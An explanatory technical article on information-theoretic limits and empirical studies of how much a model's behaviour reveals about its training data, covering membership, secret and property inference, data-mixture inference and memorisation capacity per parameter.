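# Information-theoretic bounds on what a model's behaviour can reveal about its training

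## What is there to learn about a model's training, and how is leakage measured?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program does well on a collection of examples. Because the examples shape the weights, and the weights shape the program's output, people who only use the finished model can learn about the examples. Language models, which learn to continue text, sometimes reproduce training passages word for word, including telephone numbers and addresses. They can also reveal facts about a collection as a whole, such as the share of women among a hospital's patients. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematics of communication, provides ways to measure such leakage. In some settings, it also gives a limit on how much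 any observer can learn, whatever their method or computing power.

Every such limit applies to a particular quantity. Even if a proof shows that nobody can recover any individual patient's record, someone may still be able to learn what share of the patients in the training data are women.

### From the patients to the text

Suppose a hospital takes a language model with one billion parameters and fine-tunes it, meaning trains it further on new data, in this case 15,000 dialogues between patients and doctors. An outside observer wants to learn three things: whether one particular patient's dialogue is among the 15,000; a 40-bit number in one record, such as an identifier the hospital drew at random from about 1.1 trillion possibilities; and whether 50% or 55% of the hospital's patients are women. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues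 (2025) studied a similar case with real models and real medical dialogues.

Behind the dialogues stands the training distribution, P: the mix of complaints, ages, sexes and ways of talking from which the hospital's dialogues come. The training set, S, is the sample of 15,000 that the hospital happened to collect. Training turns S into the weights, W, usually with some randomness of its own. The weights then produce the outputs, Y, in response to prompts. In symbols:

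P → S → W → Y

The arrows represent the assumption that each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Under this assumption, someone who already has all 15,000 dialogues learns nothing more about the weights from the true share of women in the source. The assumption fails if the chatbot looks up patient files while it answers, because S then affects Y without going through the weights. It also fails if an engineer picks the training settings after studying the hospital's full statistics, because P then affects W other than through S. The weights that the hospital started from are treated here as fixed.

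We can speak of information about P only if we treat P as uncertain. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) does this by drawing P at random from a "metadistribution", which represents what the learner did not know beforehand. For the hospital, the simplest metadistribution chooses with equal probability between two distributions that are identical except that women make up 50% of one and 55% of the other.

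Observers differ in how much access they have to a model. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, calls access "white-box" when the observer holds the weights and "black-box" when the observer can only send queries. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. A black-box service may return these probabilities or only the text, and it may cap the number of queries. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can generate the text, but neither step can be fully reversed.

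In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured part of that loss. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews and on news items, then tried to tell which records had been in the training set. One attacker could query the model and read its output scores. The other saw only text the model had generated and could not choose the prompts. The text-only attack reached an AUC of 0.71 on the reviews and 0.66 on the news. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random included record above a random excluded one, so 0.5 is chance. A planted test record had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through generated text as through the model's scores. A user who can write prompts but sees no scores presumably falls somewhere between the two attackers.

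### Membership, secrets and properties

Salem and colleagues describe each kind of attack as a game, an approach borrowed from cryptography. In the membership inference game, a referee draws a training set and tosses a coin. The referee then picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or a fresh record from the same distribution if it lands tails. The observer receives the record and the trained model, and guesses how the coin landed. The usual score is the "advantage", twice the success rate minus one, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on data from patients with a particular infectious disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they had the disease.

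An observer may know most of a training record and want the secret part, or may want to reconstruct the whole record. One common test adds a sentence such as "the PIN is" followed by four random digits to the training data, and measures how much access to the model narrows the search for the digits. An observer's success rate can overstate leakage, because some attributes are easy to guess without the model. Salem and colleagues therefore compare it with a baseline G, the success rate of an observer who uses only prior knowledge, and define advantage as (success − G)/(1 − G). If 90% of patients share a trait, G is 0.9, and an observer who is right 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

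The share of women is a property of the source. Attacks that infer such properties are called property inference or distribution inference, and *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) traces them to work by Ateniese and colleagues on older and much simpler kinds of model. In this game, the referee picks one of two distributions by coin toss, trains a model on a sample from it, and asks the observer which distribution it was. Huang and colleagues try to infer something slightly different, the share in the dataset itself. With 15,000 dialogues the difference hardly matters, because the share in the sample varies by chance by about 0.4 percentage points, while the two candidate shares are 5 points apart.

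Property inference can harm an institution even when it harms no individual. Huang and colleagues point out that a hospital with many HIV patients may want to keep that proportion secret to avoid stigma. This concerns the hospital's confidentiality, which is separate from each patient's privacy. Protection against one attack also does not automatically protect against the others. Salem and colleagues compared five kinds of risk and proved, for every ordered pair, either that security against the first implies security against the second or that it does not in general.

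### Four tools

**Entropy** measures uncertainty. For a quantity A that takes the value a with probability p(a), it is

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)) bits.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, illustrate entropy with a guessing game. Four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions the best strategy needs. When N outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so the hospital's random number has 40 bits of entropy. A yes-or-no fact has 1 bit at even odds and less otherwise (0.47 bits at odds of nine to one).

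**Mutual information** is the average amount by which seeing B reduces the uncertainty about A:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. Take a fair coin and an informant who misreports it 11% of the time. After the report about 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries 0.5 bits. Being right 89% of the time is worth only half of full knowledge on this scale.

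**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If an observer draws one patient at random from a population that is either 50% or 55% women, the distance between the two possible distributions of the patient's sex is 0.05. If the observer draws a hundred patients and counts the women, the distance rises to about 0.38. When both populations are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + distance)/2, which is 52.5% after one patient and 69% after a hundred. The advantage in a fair two-way game is therefore at most the total variation distance between the distributions of what the observer would see in the two cases.

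The **data processing inequality** is the theorem that processing cannot add information about a source. If A → B → C is a chain of the kind above, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). For example, if the informant's report passes through a second person who also garbles it 11% of the time, the final message is wrong in just under 20% of cases and carries 0.29 bits about the coin, down from 0.5. The inequality holds because the information that B and C together give about A equals I(A;B), since C adds nothing once B is known. That same information also equals I(A;C) plus whatever B adds once C is known, which cannot be negative, so I(A;C) cannot exceed I(A;B).

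For the hospital, the inequality gives I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;W) and I(P;Y) ≤ I(P;W). A limit on the information in the weights therefore applies to every observer further down the chain, whatever the prompts. A limit proved only for the text gives no guarantee if the weights later become public.

Processing does not always lose information about a property, though. If you toss a biased coin many times, the total number of heads contains as much information about the bias as the full sequence does. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. A model could similarly discard nearly everything about its individual records and still keep all the information they contain about the share of women.

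### Dividing the information in the weights

The total that the weights hold about the training set, I(S;W), mixes facts about the source with facts about the particular records. The chain rule for mutual information separates them. It allows one to write the information that S and P jointly share with W in two ways:

I(S,P;W) = I(P;W) + I(S;W|P)

I(S,P;W) = I(S;W) + I(P;W|S)

The last quantity, I(P;W|S), is zero, because the weights depend on the distribution only through the training set. Hence

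**I(S;W) = I(P;W) + I(S;W|P).**

Here I(P;W) is the distributional information, and I(S;W|P) is the information the weights hold about the records drawn, beyond what follows from the source. Brown and colleagues explain this second term as how much an observer who knows P completely, but has not seen the data, would still learn from the model. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) derives the same identity and calls this second term excess memorisation. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term unintended memorisation and counts the rest as generalisation.

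A toy example illustrates the split. A clinic treats either only women or only men, with equal probability, and has ten records, each containing the patient's sex and a random 40-bit number. The numbers contribute 400 bits and the sex, which is the same in every record, contributes 1, so the records hold 401 bits in total. The split for three possible models is as follows.

| What the weights store | Total, in bits | About the distribution | About the records drawn |
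|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 401 | 1 | 400 |
| One patient's number | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only the sex | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model with the smallest total reveals the clinic's policy completely. More generally, if F is the answer to any yes-or-no question about the distribution, then I(F;W) ≤ H(F) ≤ 1 bit, whatever the size of the dataset. A larger dataset makes F easier to learn, because each record adds a little evidence, but storing the answer still takes at most one bit.

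A cap on total leakage protects large secrets far better than small facts. Suppose a model's outputs provably carry at most 1 bit about the training set. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of entropy, so by Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum error rate, an observer has at most about a 15% chance of guessing it. Under the same cap, the observer could still learn with certainty whether the share of women in the training set is 50% or 55%.

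The distinction between the source and the sample is slightly different from the one between the group and the individual. An observer who knows that the source has exactly 50% women still can't tell how many women are among the 15,000, and that count has an entropy of about 8 bits. Although the count describes the whole dataset, what the model reveals about it to this observer is part of I(S;W|P).

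### Bounds and attacks

An upper bound on leakage is a proof that no observer can learn more than a stated amount, as long as its assumptions hold. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, the bound may be loose, and a bound on mutual information limits only the average leakage. If a training procedure exposes a patient's 40-bit number in one run out of a thousand and reveals nothing about it otherwise, the mutual information is only 0.04 bits, even though the patient's whole number is exposed in that one run. Salem and colleagues make the related point that average risk can hide a much higher risk for people whose records are unusual.

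There are also lower bounds on how much a model must memorise. Brown and colleagues proved that for some prediction tasks, with n records of d bits each, every learner of near-optimal accuracy must retain a constant fraction of all nd bits, even after subtracting information about the distribution. Their tasks contain many small subpopulations that appear in the data only once. The learner cannot tell from a single example which details matter, so it has to keep almost all of them. Less memorisation is needed when there is more data. In one clustering problem that Feldman and colleagues analysed, it falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples per cluster. These tasks are deliberately simplified, with subpopulations that are independent in a way that real language is not, and the results do not give a figure for the hospital's model. They do show that accurate learning sometimes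 requires memorising irrelevant detail. Brown and colleagues also caution that such a theorem does not show that anyone could extract the information with a feasible amount of computing, although their own attacks on simple networks did recover training examples.

If an attack succeeds more often than the baseline allows, the excess is a lower bound on how much that particular system leaks. Meeus and colleagues recommend such audits as a complement to proven upper bounds. The baseline needs care, because a model can produce a string that it never stored. Morris and colleagues point out that a model that correctly answers a question about 2¹⁰⁰ may be doing arithmetic rather than recalling that training example. A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If an attack on the hospital's model finds nothing, the model may not leak, or the attacker may have asked the wrong questions,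 and without an upper bound we can't tell which.

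## How much do models reveal about the make-up of their training data in practice?

Attempts to infer facts about a whole training dataset from a model have ranged from near-chance guesses to estimates within about one percentage point of the truth. Part of that spread comes from differences in the data and training method, and the rest comes from weak attacks and a misleading unit of measurement.

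### Guessing between two distributions

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, generalized the property inference game. A trainer and an observer both know a public distribution D and two functions, G₀ and G₁, that alter it. For example, G₀ might set the share of women to 50% and G₁ to 20%. A coin toss decides whether the training set comes from G₀(D) or G₁(D), and the observer has to use the trained model to work out which it was. Since both candidates derive from the same D, they differ only in the property under test. The property can also be something other than a share, such as the average number of links per node in a graph.

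They played this game on five datasets: census records, from which a model predicts income; photographs of celebrities; X-rays of children's hands, from which a model predicts whether the child is above a certain age; a graph of citations between computer science papers; and graphs of network traffic containing botnets. They tried three attacks. In the Loss Test, the observer runs the model on fresh data from each candidate distribution and picks the one on which it is more accurate. In the Threshold Test, the observer also trains 50 models on each candidate to find the accuracy level that best separates the two groups. In the third attack, which needs access to the model's weights, the observer trains 800 models on each candidate, then trains another network, a meta-classifier, to tell from a model's weights which candidate it was trained on.

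Census models revealed little about the share of women in their training data. The two candidate shares had to differ by 50 percentage points before the best attack was right 75% of the time. For the X-ray models, a difference of 20 points was enough, and at 30 points the meta-classifier was right at least 90% of the time. Suri and Evans could not explain why the X-ray models leaked so much more.

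Suri and Evans also found that poorly controlled experiments can exaggerate leakage. Ganju and colleagues had earlier reported 97% accuracy at telling whether a model was trained on census data with 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that result, but accuracy fell to 62% once they kept the observer's data separate from the trainer's and matched the training sets in size and label balance. The original attack had apparently picked up other differences between the datasets.

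### Counting leaked records

An accuracy of 95% means more when the candidates are 50% and 52% than when they are 50% and 100%. To put such results on one scale, Suri and Evans convert accuracy into a number of records, n_leaked. They intend it as the number of random draws from the training distribution that would let an ideal statistician guess equally well. For an attack with accuracy ω,

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r,

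where r is the larger of two ratios: the smaller candidate share divided by the larger, and the same ratio for the records that lack the property. For 50% against 52% at 95% accuracy, 4ω(1 − ω) is 0.19 and r is 0.50/0.52, or about 0.962, which gives n_leaked ≈ 42. The median for the best attack was 0.2 for women in the census data, 6.2 for the X-rays and 30.6 for the citation graph.

42 is far too small. Suppose a statistician draws n people and guesses "52%" if more than 51% of them are women. The share of women in the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, and the guess is right 95% of the time when the one-point margin equals 1.645 standard deviations. That requires n ≈ (1.645 × 0.5/0.01)², or roughly 6,800 draws. With 42 draws, even the best test is right only about 55% of the time.

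The discrepancy arises because Suri and Evans prove an upper bound on the accuracy possible with n draws, then solve for n as if a real test could reach that bound. Their proof starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two distributions. This measures the evidence from one draw, and for 50% against 52% it is 0.0008 nats, because draws that favour one candidate nearly cancel draws that favour the other. The proof replaces this average with the logarithm of the largest possible ratio, 0.039, which is 49 times as large. Without that replacement, the formula would give about 2,070 draws. The remaining factor of about three comes from the inequality that bounds total variation distance using KL divergence.

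The error shrinks when the candidates are far apart. For 50% against 100%, the formula gives 2.4 draws and a real test needs four.

An attack with n_leaked = 42 is therefore worth at least 42 random records, and possibly thousands. Suri and Evans concluded from small values of n_leaked that most of their attacks were less accurate than the best test on two random records. This does not follow from the formula, which gives only a lower bound, though it is sometimes true. For example, their attack on the census data distinguished 20% women from 90% with 70% accuracy, while looking at the sex of one random person would give 85%. n_leaked is still usable as a lower bound, and for a fixed pair of candidates it ranks attacks exactly as accuracy does. It is unreliable for comparing attacks on pairs with very different gaps.

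Suri and Evans also trained meta-classifiers to estimate the share directly. They scored these estimates with a different formula, α(1 − α) divided by the squared error, where α is the true share. The result is the number of random draws that would give an equally accurate estimate of the share. The X-ray models scored 269, with a squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. Part of the rise from 6.2 to 269 comes from the change of scale, because the same models scored 15 when Suri and Evans used the direct estimates to make two-way guesses.

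A lucky guess can also score highly under the second formula. Someone who always answers "50%" would score 24 whenever the truth is 40%. The census models scored 6.0 for the share of white people, but the squared error was 0.091, barely better than the 0.1 that Suri and Evans expected from always answering 50%, so that result is almost no evidence of leakage. The X-ray result is strong evidence of it.

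### Better attacks and better models

Some of the low figures reflected weak attacks. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger one that needs only a model's output probabilities. The observer trains a group of "shadow models" on each candidate distribution, gives them and the target model the same inputs, and uses KL divergence to check which group's outputs are closer to the target's. On a newer census dataset, with candidate distributions of 50% and 20% women, the Threshold Test did no better than chance, while the new attack was right 90% of the time. On Texas hospital records, three older attacks did no better than chance and the new one was right 89% of the time.

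In most settings, the attack on the model's outputs beat the best attack on its weights. By the data processing inequality, the outputs cannot hold more information about the training data than the weights do, so the weight attack must have left some information unused. When the output attack used labels instead of probabilities, its average accuracy on the census models fell only from 82.5% to 77.3%.

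Suri and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to reveal more about the distribution, with a correlation above 0.55 between task accuracy and n_leaked. Their explanation is that a model cannot reveal patterns in its source that it has not learned. On the celebrity photographs, the attack worked well after one pass through the training data, improved with further training, and then weakened once the model began to overfit, or fit accidents of its training set. Overfitting is known to make membership inference easier, so the two risks can move in opposite directions.

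This evidence is only suggestive. The attack may have weakened because the target no longer resembled the observer's shadow models. This happened with differentially private training, which looked more protective until the observer trained the shadow models the same way. Simple models also leaked more than complex ones in some tests. When the observer used the same type of model as the trainer, the attack was always right about linear census models but only 82.5% of the time about two-layer networks.

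### Language models and medical dialogues

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on dialogues between patients and doctors in two ways. Question-answering mode trained the models to predict only the doctor's answer from the patient's message, while chat-completion mode trained them to predict every token, including the patient's words. The researchers tried to infer the proportion of women among the patients, using sets of 6,500 dialogues with 30%, 50% or 70% women. They also tried to infer what share of 50,000 dialogues concerned mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%).

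Their simpler attack gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts, and counts how many describe a woman. The other attack uses shadow models trained on data with seven different shares of women. It selects words whose frequency in generated text varies with the share, such as "her" and "ovaries", and learns to estimate the share from those frequencies. For this, the attacker needs similar dialogues and knowledge of the training procedure. The errors for women, averaged over the three true shares, were as follows, in percentage points:

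| Model | Counting patients, answers only | Counting patients, whole dialogues | Word frequencies, answers only | Word frequencies, whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

An estimate with an error of about one percentage point would usually be enough to tell whether the hospital's patients are 50% or 55% women. For Llama-3 trained on whole dialogues, only 500 generated samples were needed to bring the error below two points. Asking the model directly for the percentage worked badly, with an average error of about 13 points for Llama-3 in both modes.

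Whole-dialogue training exposes more because patients reveal their sex mainly in their own messages. A model that learns to write those messages has to learn how often they come from women. A model trained only on answers learns how a doctor replies to a given message, which need not depend on the mix of patients. When asked to write a patient's message, it writes largely as it did before fine-tuning, when 63% to 68% of the patients that the three models wrote were women. Llama-1, trained on answers only, missed a true share of 30% by 36.5 points, so its estimate must have been about 66%. It missed a true share of 70% by only 1.5 points, but this is little evidence of leakage, since the model would have given a similar estimate without fine-tuning.

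A model still reveals some information about its training data after answers-only training, as the word-frequency results show. But the word-frequency attack depends on good shadow models. When Huang and colleagues built them from Llama-3 to attack Llama-1, the errors in question-answering mode rose from about 7 points to about 20 at true shares of 30% and 70%. In chat-completion mode, the change made little difference.

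Diagnoses appear in both the question and the answer, and the counting attack worked in both modes. For Llama-3 trained on answers only, the attack's error was 1.4 percentage points for mental disorders and 1.8 for digestive disorders, compared with 3.5 and 4.6 for the model before fine-tuning. The error was larger for childbirth, at 7.7 points on a true share of 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to write about childbirth.

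### Hiding a known property

A hospital that knows which fact it wants to hide can change the training set. Suri and colleagues tested under-sampling, which discards records from the larger group until the groups are equal, and over-sampling, which duplicates records from the smaller one. On the census data, under-sampling cut the average accuracy of their attack from 82.5% to 56.7%, while the model's accuracy at its own task fell by only 0.4 points. On the X-rays, where the hidden property was the children's age group, the attack's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 59.1%.

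Fixing the size of each group in advance can give exact protection. Suppose the hospital trains on 6,000 dialogues with women and 6,000 with men, chosen at random within each group. If the two candidate distributions differ only in the share of women, and the hospital has enough dialogues of both kinds, the training set has the same distribution in both cases. The weights then contain no information about whether the original share was 50% or 55%. Ordinary under-sampling lacks this guarantee because the size of the smaller group determines how much data remains. From 15,000 dialogues, a 50% share of women leaves about 15,000 and a 55% share leaves about 13,500. An observer who can detect this difference can infer the share. When the observer under-sampled the shadow models' training data in the same way, the attack on the census models recovered to 80.4%.

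Resampling protects only the properties the trainer thought of. It also discards or repeats data, and it can change how well the model performs for different groups. In the X-ray experiments, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) changed by as much as 20%, in opposite directions for different groups.

Huang and colleagues changed the temperature of an already fine-tuned language model. This setting controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% produced estimates of 20%, 45% and 87%. The estimates are wrong but in the right order, so an observer who knows the temperature could correct them.

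*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* describes a more lasting change, in which further training rewards the model for writing about whichever sex is under-represented until that sex's share of the generated text reaches a chosen target. In the experiments, this weakened both the counting attack and the word-frequency attack. The method directly steers the quantity that the counting attack measures, and the paper gives no proof that it protects against other attacks or against someone who holds the weights.

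### Recovering the recipe of a large model

Developers of large language models rarely disclose how much of their training text is code, books or web pages. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes trying to recover this mixture as the inverse of the usual problem of choosing a good one.

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the mixture of text used to train a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The common method for building one, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in its training text. Each merge in the resulting ordered list therefore implies that the chosen pair was at least as common in that text as every other pair at that point. Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in sample texts of each category and solved for the mixture that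 violates these inequalities least. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, and about 1.3 percentage points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary.

They estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that non-English text made up 39% for GPT-4o's. However, a tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's. For the first LLaMA model, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, while the published recipe for the model itself lists 4.5%. A limit on what the weights reveal also does not cover the tokenizer, because the tokenizer is a separate product of the developer's data and lies outside the chain P → S → W → Y. Companies often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the weights secret.

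Other studies use text that the models generate. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) classified 2,048 texts per model, each generated from one random token, and found that the resulting proportions roughly matched the known training mixtures. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) used 5,000 to 10,000 free generations per model. The share of web text in these generations had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the training data, but features of style matched less well.

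In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) added a correction for the classifier's mistakes. They measured how often it mistook each domain for each of the others, then looked for the mixture that would produce the observed classifications. Their score is one minus the total variation distance between the estimated and the true mixture. With six broad domains, the score was 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. It fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 domains, and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

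High scores on broad domains are less impressive than they look, because web text dominates most mixtures. Luo and colleagues finalized their method on earlier models in the open OLMo family and then tested it on OLMo-3, where it scored 86.4%. An observer who assumed that OLMo-3 had OLMo-1B's published mixture would have scored 87.6%. The method estimated that books made up 3.4% of OLMo-3's mixture, but their true share was 12.6%.

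A controlled test gives better evidence that a model's outputs reflect the make-up of its training data. Luo and colleagues trained small models on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the text was toxic, and estimated those shares from the outputs as 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%.

If two sources look the same, they cannot be told apart however much text the model generates. When Luo and colleagues tried to estimate separate shares for Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and C4, a filtered version of it, the score for a LLaMA model fell from 95% to 42%. The method also assumes that a model given a neutral prompt writes about each domain roughly as often as that domain appeared in its training data. Luo and colleagues warn that extensive training after pretraining can break this assumption, and commercial chatbots go through a great deal of such training.

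## Does the number of parameters limit what can leak?

A trained model is a file of limited size, so it can hold only a limited amount of information about its training data. If the file consists of N weights with b bits each, it has 2^(bN) possible contents. Since entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possibilities,

I(S;W) ≤ H(W) ≤ bN bits.

Developers often publish weights in 16-bit precision. At that precision, the hospital's one-billion-parameter model can hold at most 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) of information about its training set. This limit holds for any training method and any observer. By the data processing inequality, it also applies to everything the model's outputs could reveal.

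The number of parameters sets no limit unless their precision is also known. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can memorise n labels with only about √n parameters if the inputs are different enough from each other. A million yes-or-no labels would therefore take roughly a thousand parameters. But a million arbitrary labels contain a million bits, so each of those parameters would need at least a thousand bits of precision, while real weights have 32 or fewer.

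For the hospital, the bound is far too loose to protect anyone. It allows more than a million bits per dialogue, while a dialogue of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 7,800 bits. The weights could therefore store every dialogue more than a hundred times over. But trained models use only a fraction of this capacity, and several groups have tried to measure how much.

### Filling a model with random text

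Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. That makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. One random sequence doesn't help predict another, so a model can beat chance on a training sequence only if it has stored something about that sequence.

Morris and colleagues counted the stored bits using the probability p that the trained model gives to each sequence. Encoding a sequence with the model takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 704 bits if the model has stored nothing about it. If training reduces this to 100, the model has stored 604 bits about that sequence. The model's total memorisation is the sum of these reductions over the training set.

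They then repeated the training with larger and larger datasets. A model memorised nearly all of a small dataset, so the total memorised grew with the dataset until it levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2026 version of their paper, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps this estimate.

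Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average measured capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits therefore stored nothing about the data, or at least nothing that appeared in the model's predictions.

### Why other studies found different figures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The wording usually changed each time a biography appeared, and the capacity measure counted only the facts. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant "junk" text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting the same special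 token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing.

Which parameters one counts also matters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall a given number of random facts perfectly. The number of facts grew exponentially with the width of the network. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter because every entity in the facts had its own row of weights in the embedding table, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. For the largest dataset, with 49,920 facts, this table made up 99% of all parameters. Storing the facts' roughly 700,000 bits in the other 4,617 parameters alone would have required about 152 bits per parameter, which the storage bound rules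 out. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter across their six largest datasets.

They also showed that the number of parameters needed depends heavily on tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of facts. When they also tuned settings such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, the required number grew much more slowly. Researchers who stop tuning early can therefore underestimate how many facts a model can store.

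Song and Ye (2026) report the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* Grokking is the delay that sometimes occurs between a model fitting its training data and doing well on new examples. Song and Ye's two-layer transformers memorised one random label for each four-token input, so each example had only one token to learn. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to predict all 64 tokens in each example. This may explain part of the gap, but the architecture and the training also differed.

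Some developers freeze a model and train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which they can share as a separate file. LoRA is the best-known method. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence experiment with such adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while retraining the full model gave 3.95, close to the earlier result. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, one attached to the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for one attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. The measured capacities were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, when they were still rising slowly.

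A further test by Tan and colleagues gives the clearest reason not to treat any of these figures as a ceiling. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer was so weak that no token could receive a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. Adding a single trainable number to scale the output raised the figure to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than four times as much.

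All the measurements describe what one training recipe stored and what the model's predictions then revealed. Someone who deliberately hides data in the weights could store more. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits did not reduce the number of facts a model stored, which suggests that about half the bits in a 16-bit file could hold other data. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. A guaranteed bound therefore has to use the full precision of the weights.

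### When the data no longer fit

Random text has no general patterns, so everything a model learns from it is about particular records. Ordinary text contains both general patterns and details specific to each record. To separate what a model learns about each, Morris and colleagues compared the trained model with a reference model that had learned the general distribution of text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the 50-bit difference counts as unintended memorisation. Savings that the reference model also achieves count as intended memorisation, or generalisation. The result depends on the quality of the reference model, because any general knowledge it lacks can be counted as unintended memorisation.

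On web text without duplicates, unintended memorisation grew with the dataset until it reached the capacity measured on random text, then fell as the dataset grew further. Morris and colleagues explain that a model without room for every record does better by learning patterns that many records share. A shortage of parameters can therefore protect the average record while the model continues to learn and reveal facts about the source.

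The same experiments gave a scaling law for membership inference. The attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model gives it a high enough probability. Its F1 score combines the share of its "member" guesses that are correct with the share of members it finds. The score is 1 for a perfect attack and 0.5 for coin tosses when half the candidates are members. The law has the form

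F1 = ½ (1 + c₁ σ(c₂(|D|/C + c₃))),

where |D| is the size of the dataset, C is the model's capacity, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Because c₂ is negative, the score falls from about 1 to 0.5 as the dataset outgrows the model. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, but with its constants that would make large datasets easier to attack, contrary to its own results.)

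Morris and colleagues fitted the law on small models and tested it on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The predictions were good near the two ends of the curve and less accurate in the steep middle. For modern language models, which train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, the law predicts that the attack does no better than chance.

That prediction applies to one simple attack on an average record that occurs once. It does not limit what a better attack could do, and it is a poor guide to unusual or repeated records. For the hospital, though, the same law implies that membership could become easy to infer if the model were trained for long enough, because 15,000 dialogues are tiny compared with the capacity of a billion parameters.

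### How a small average can include whole books

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the proportions of Llama 3 8B, that is about 0.002 bits per token when spread evenly over the corpus. The hard limit for 16-bit weights is 16 gigabytes, which is still less than 0.01 bits per token.

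Suppose a typical token takes 2 bits to encode for someone who already knows the language well. Ignoring repetition, the corpus then contains 30 trillion bits that can't be inferred from general knowledge. That is over 200 times the hard limit and about 1,000 times the measured capacity, so the model can't have stored the whole corpus.

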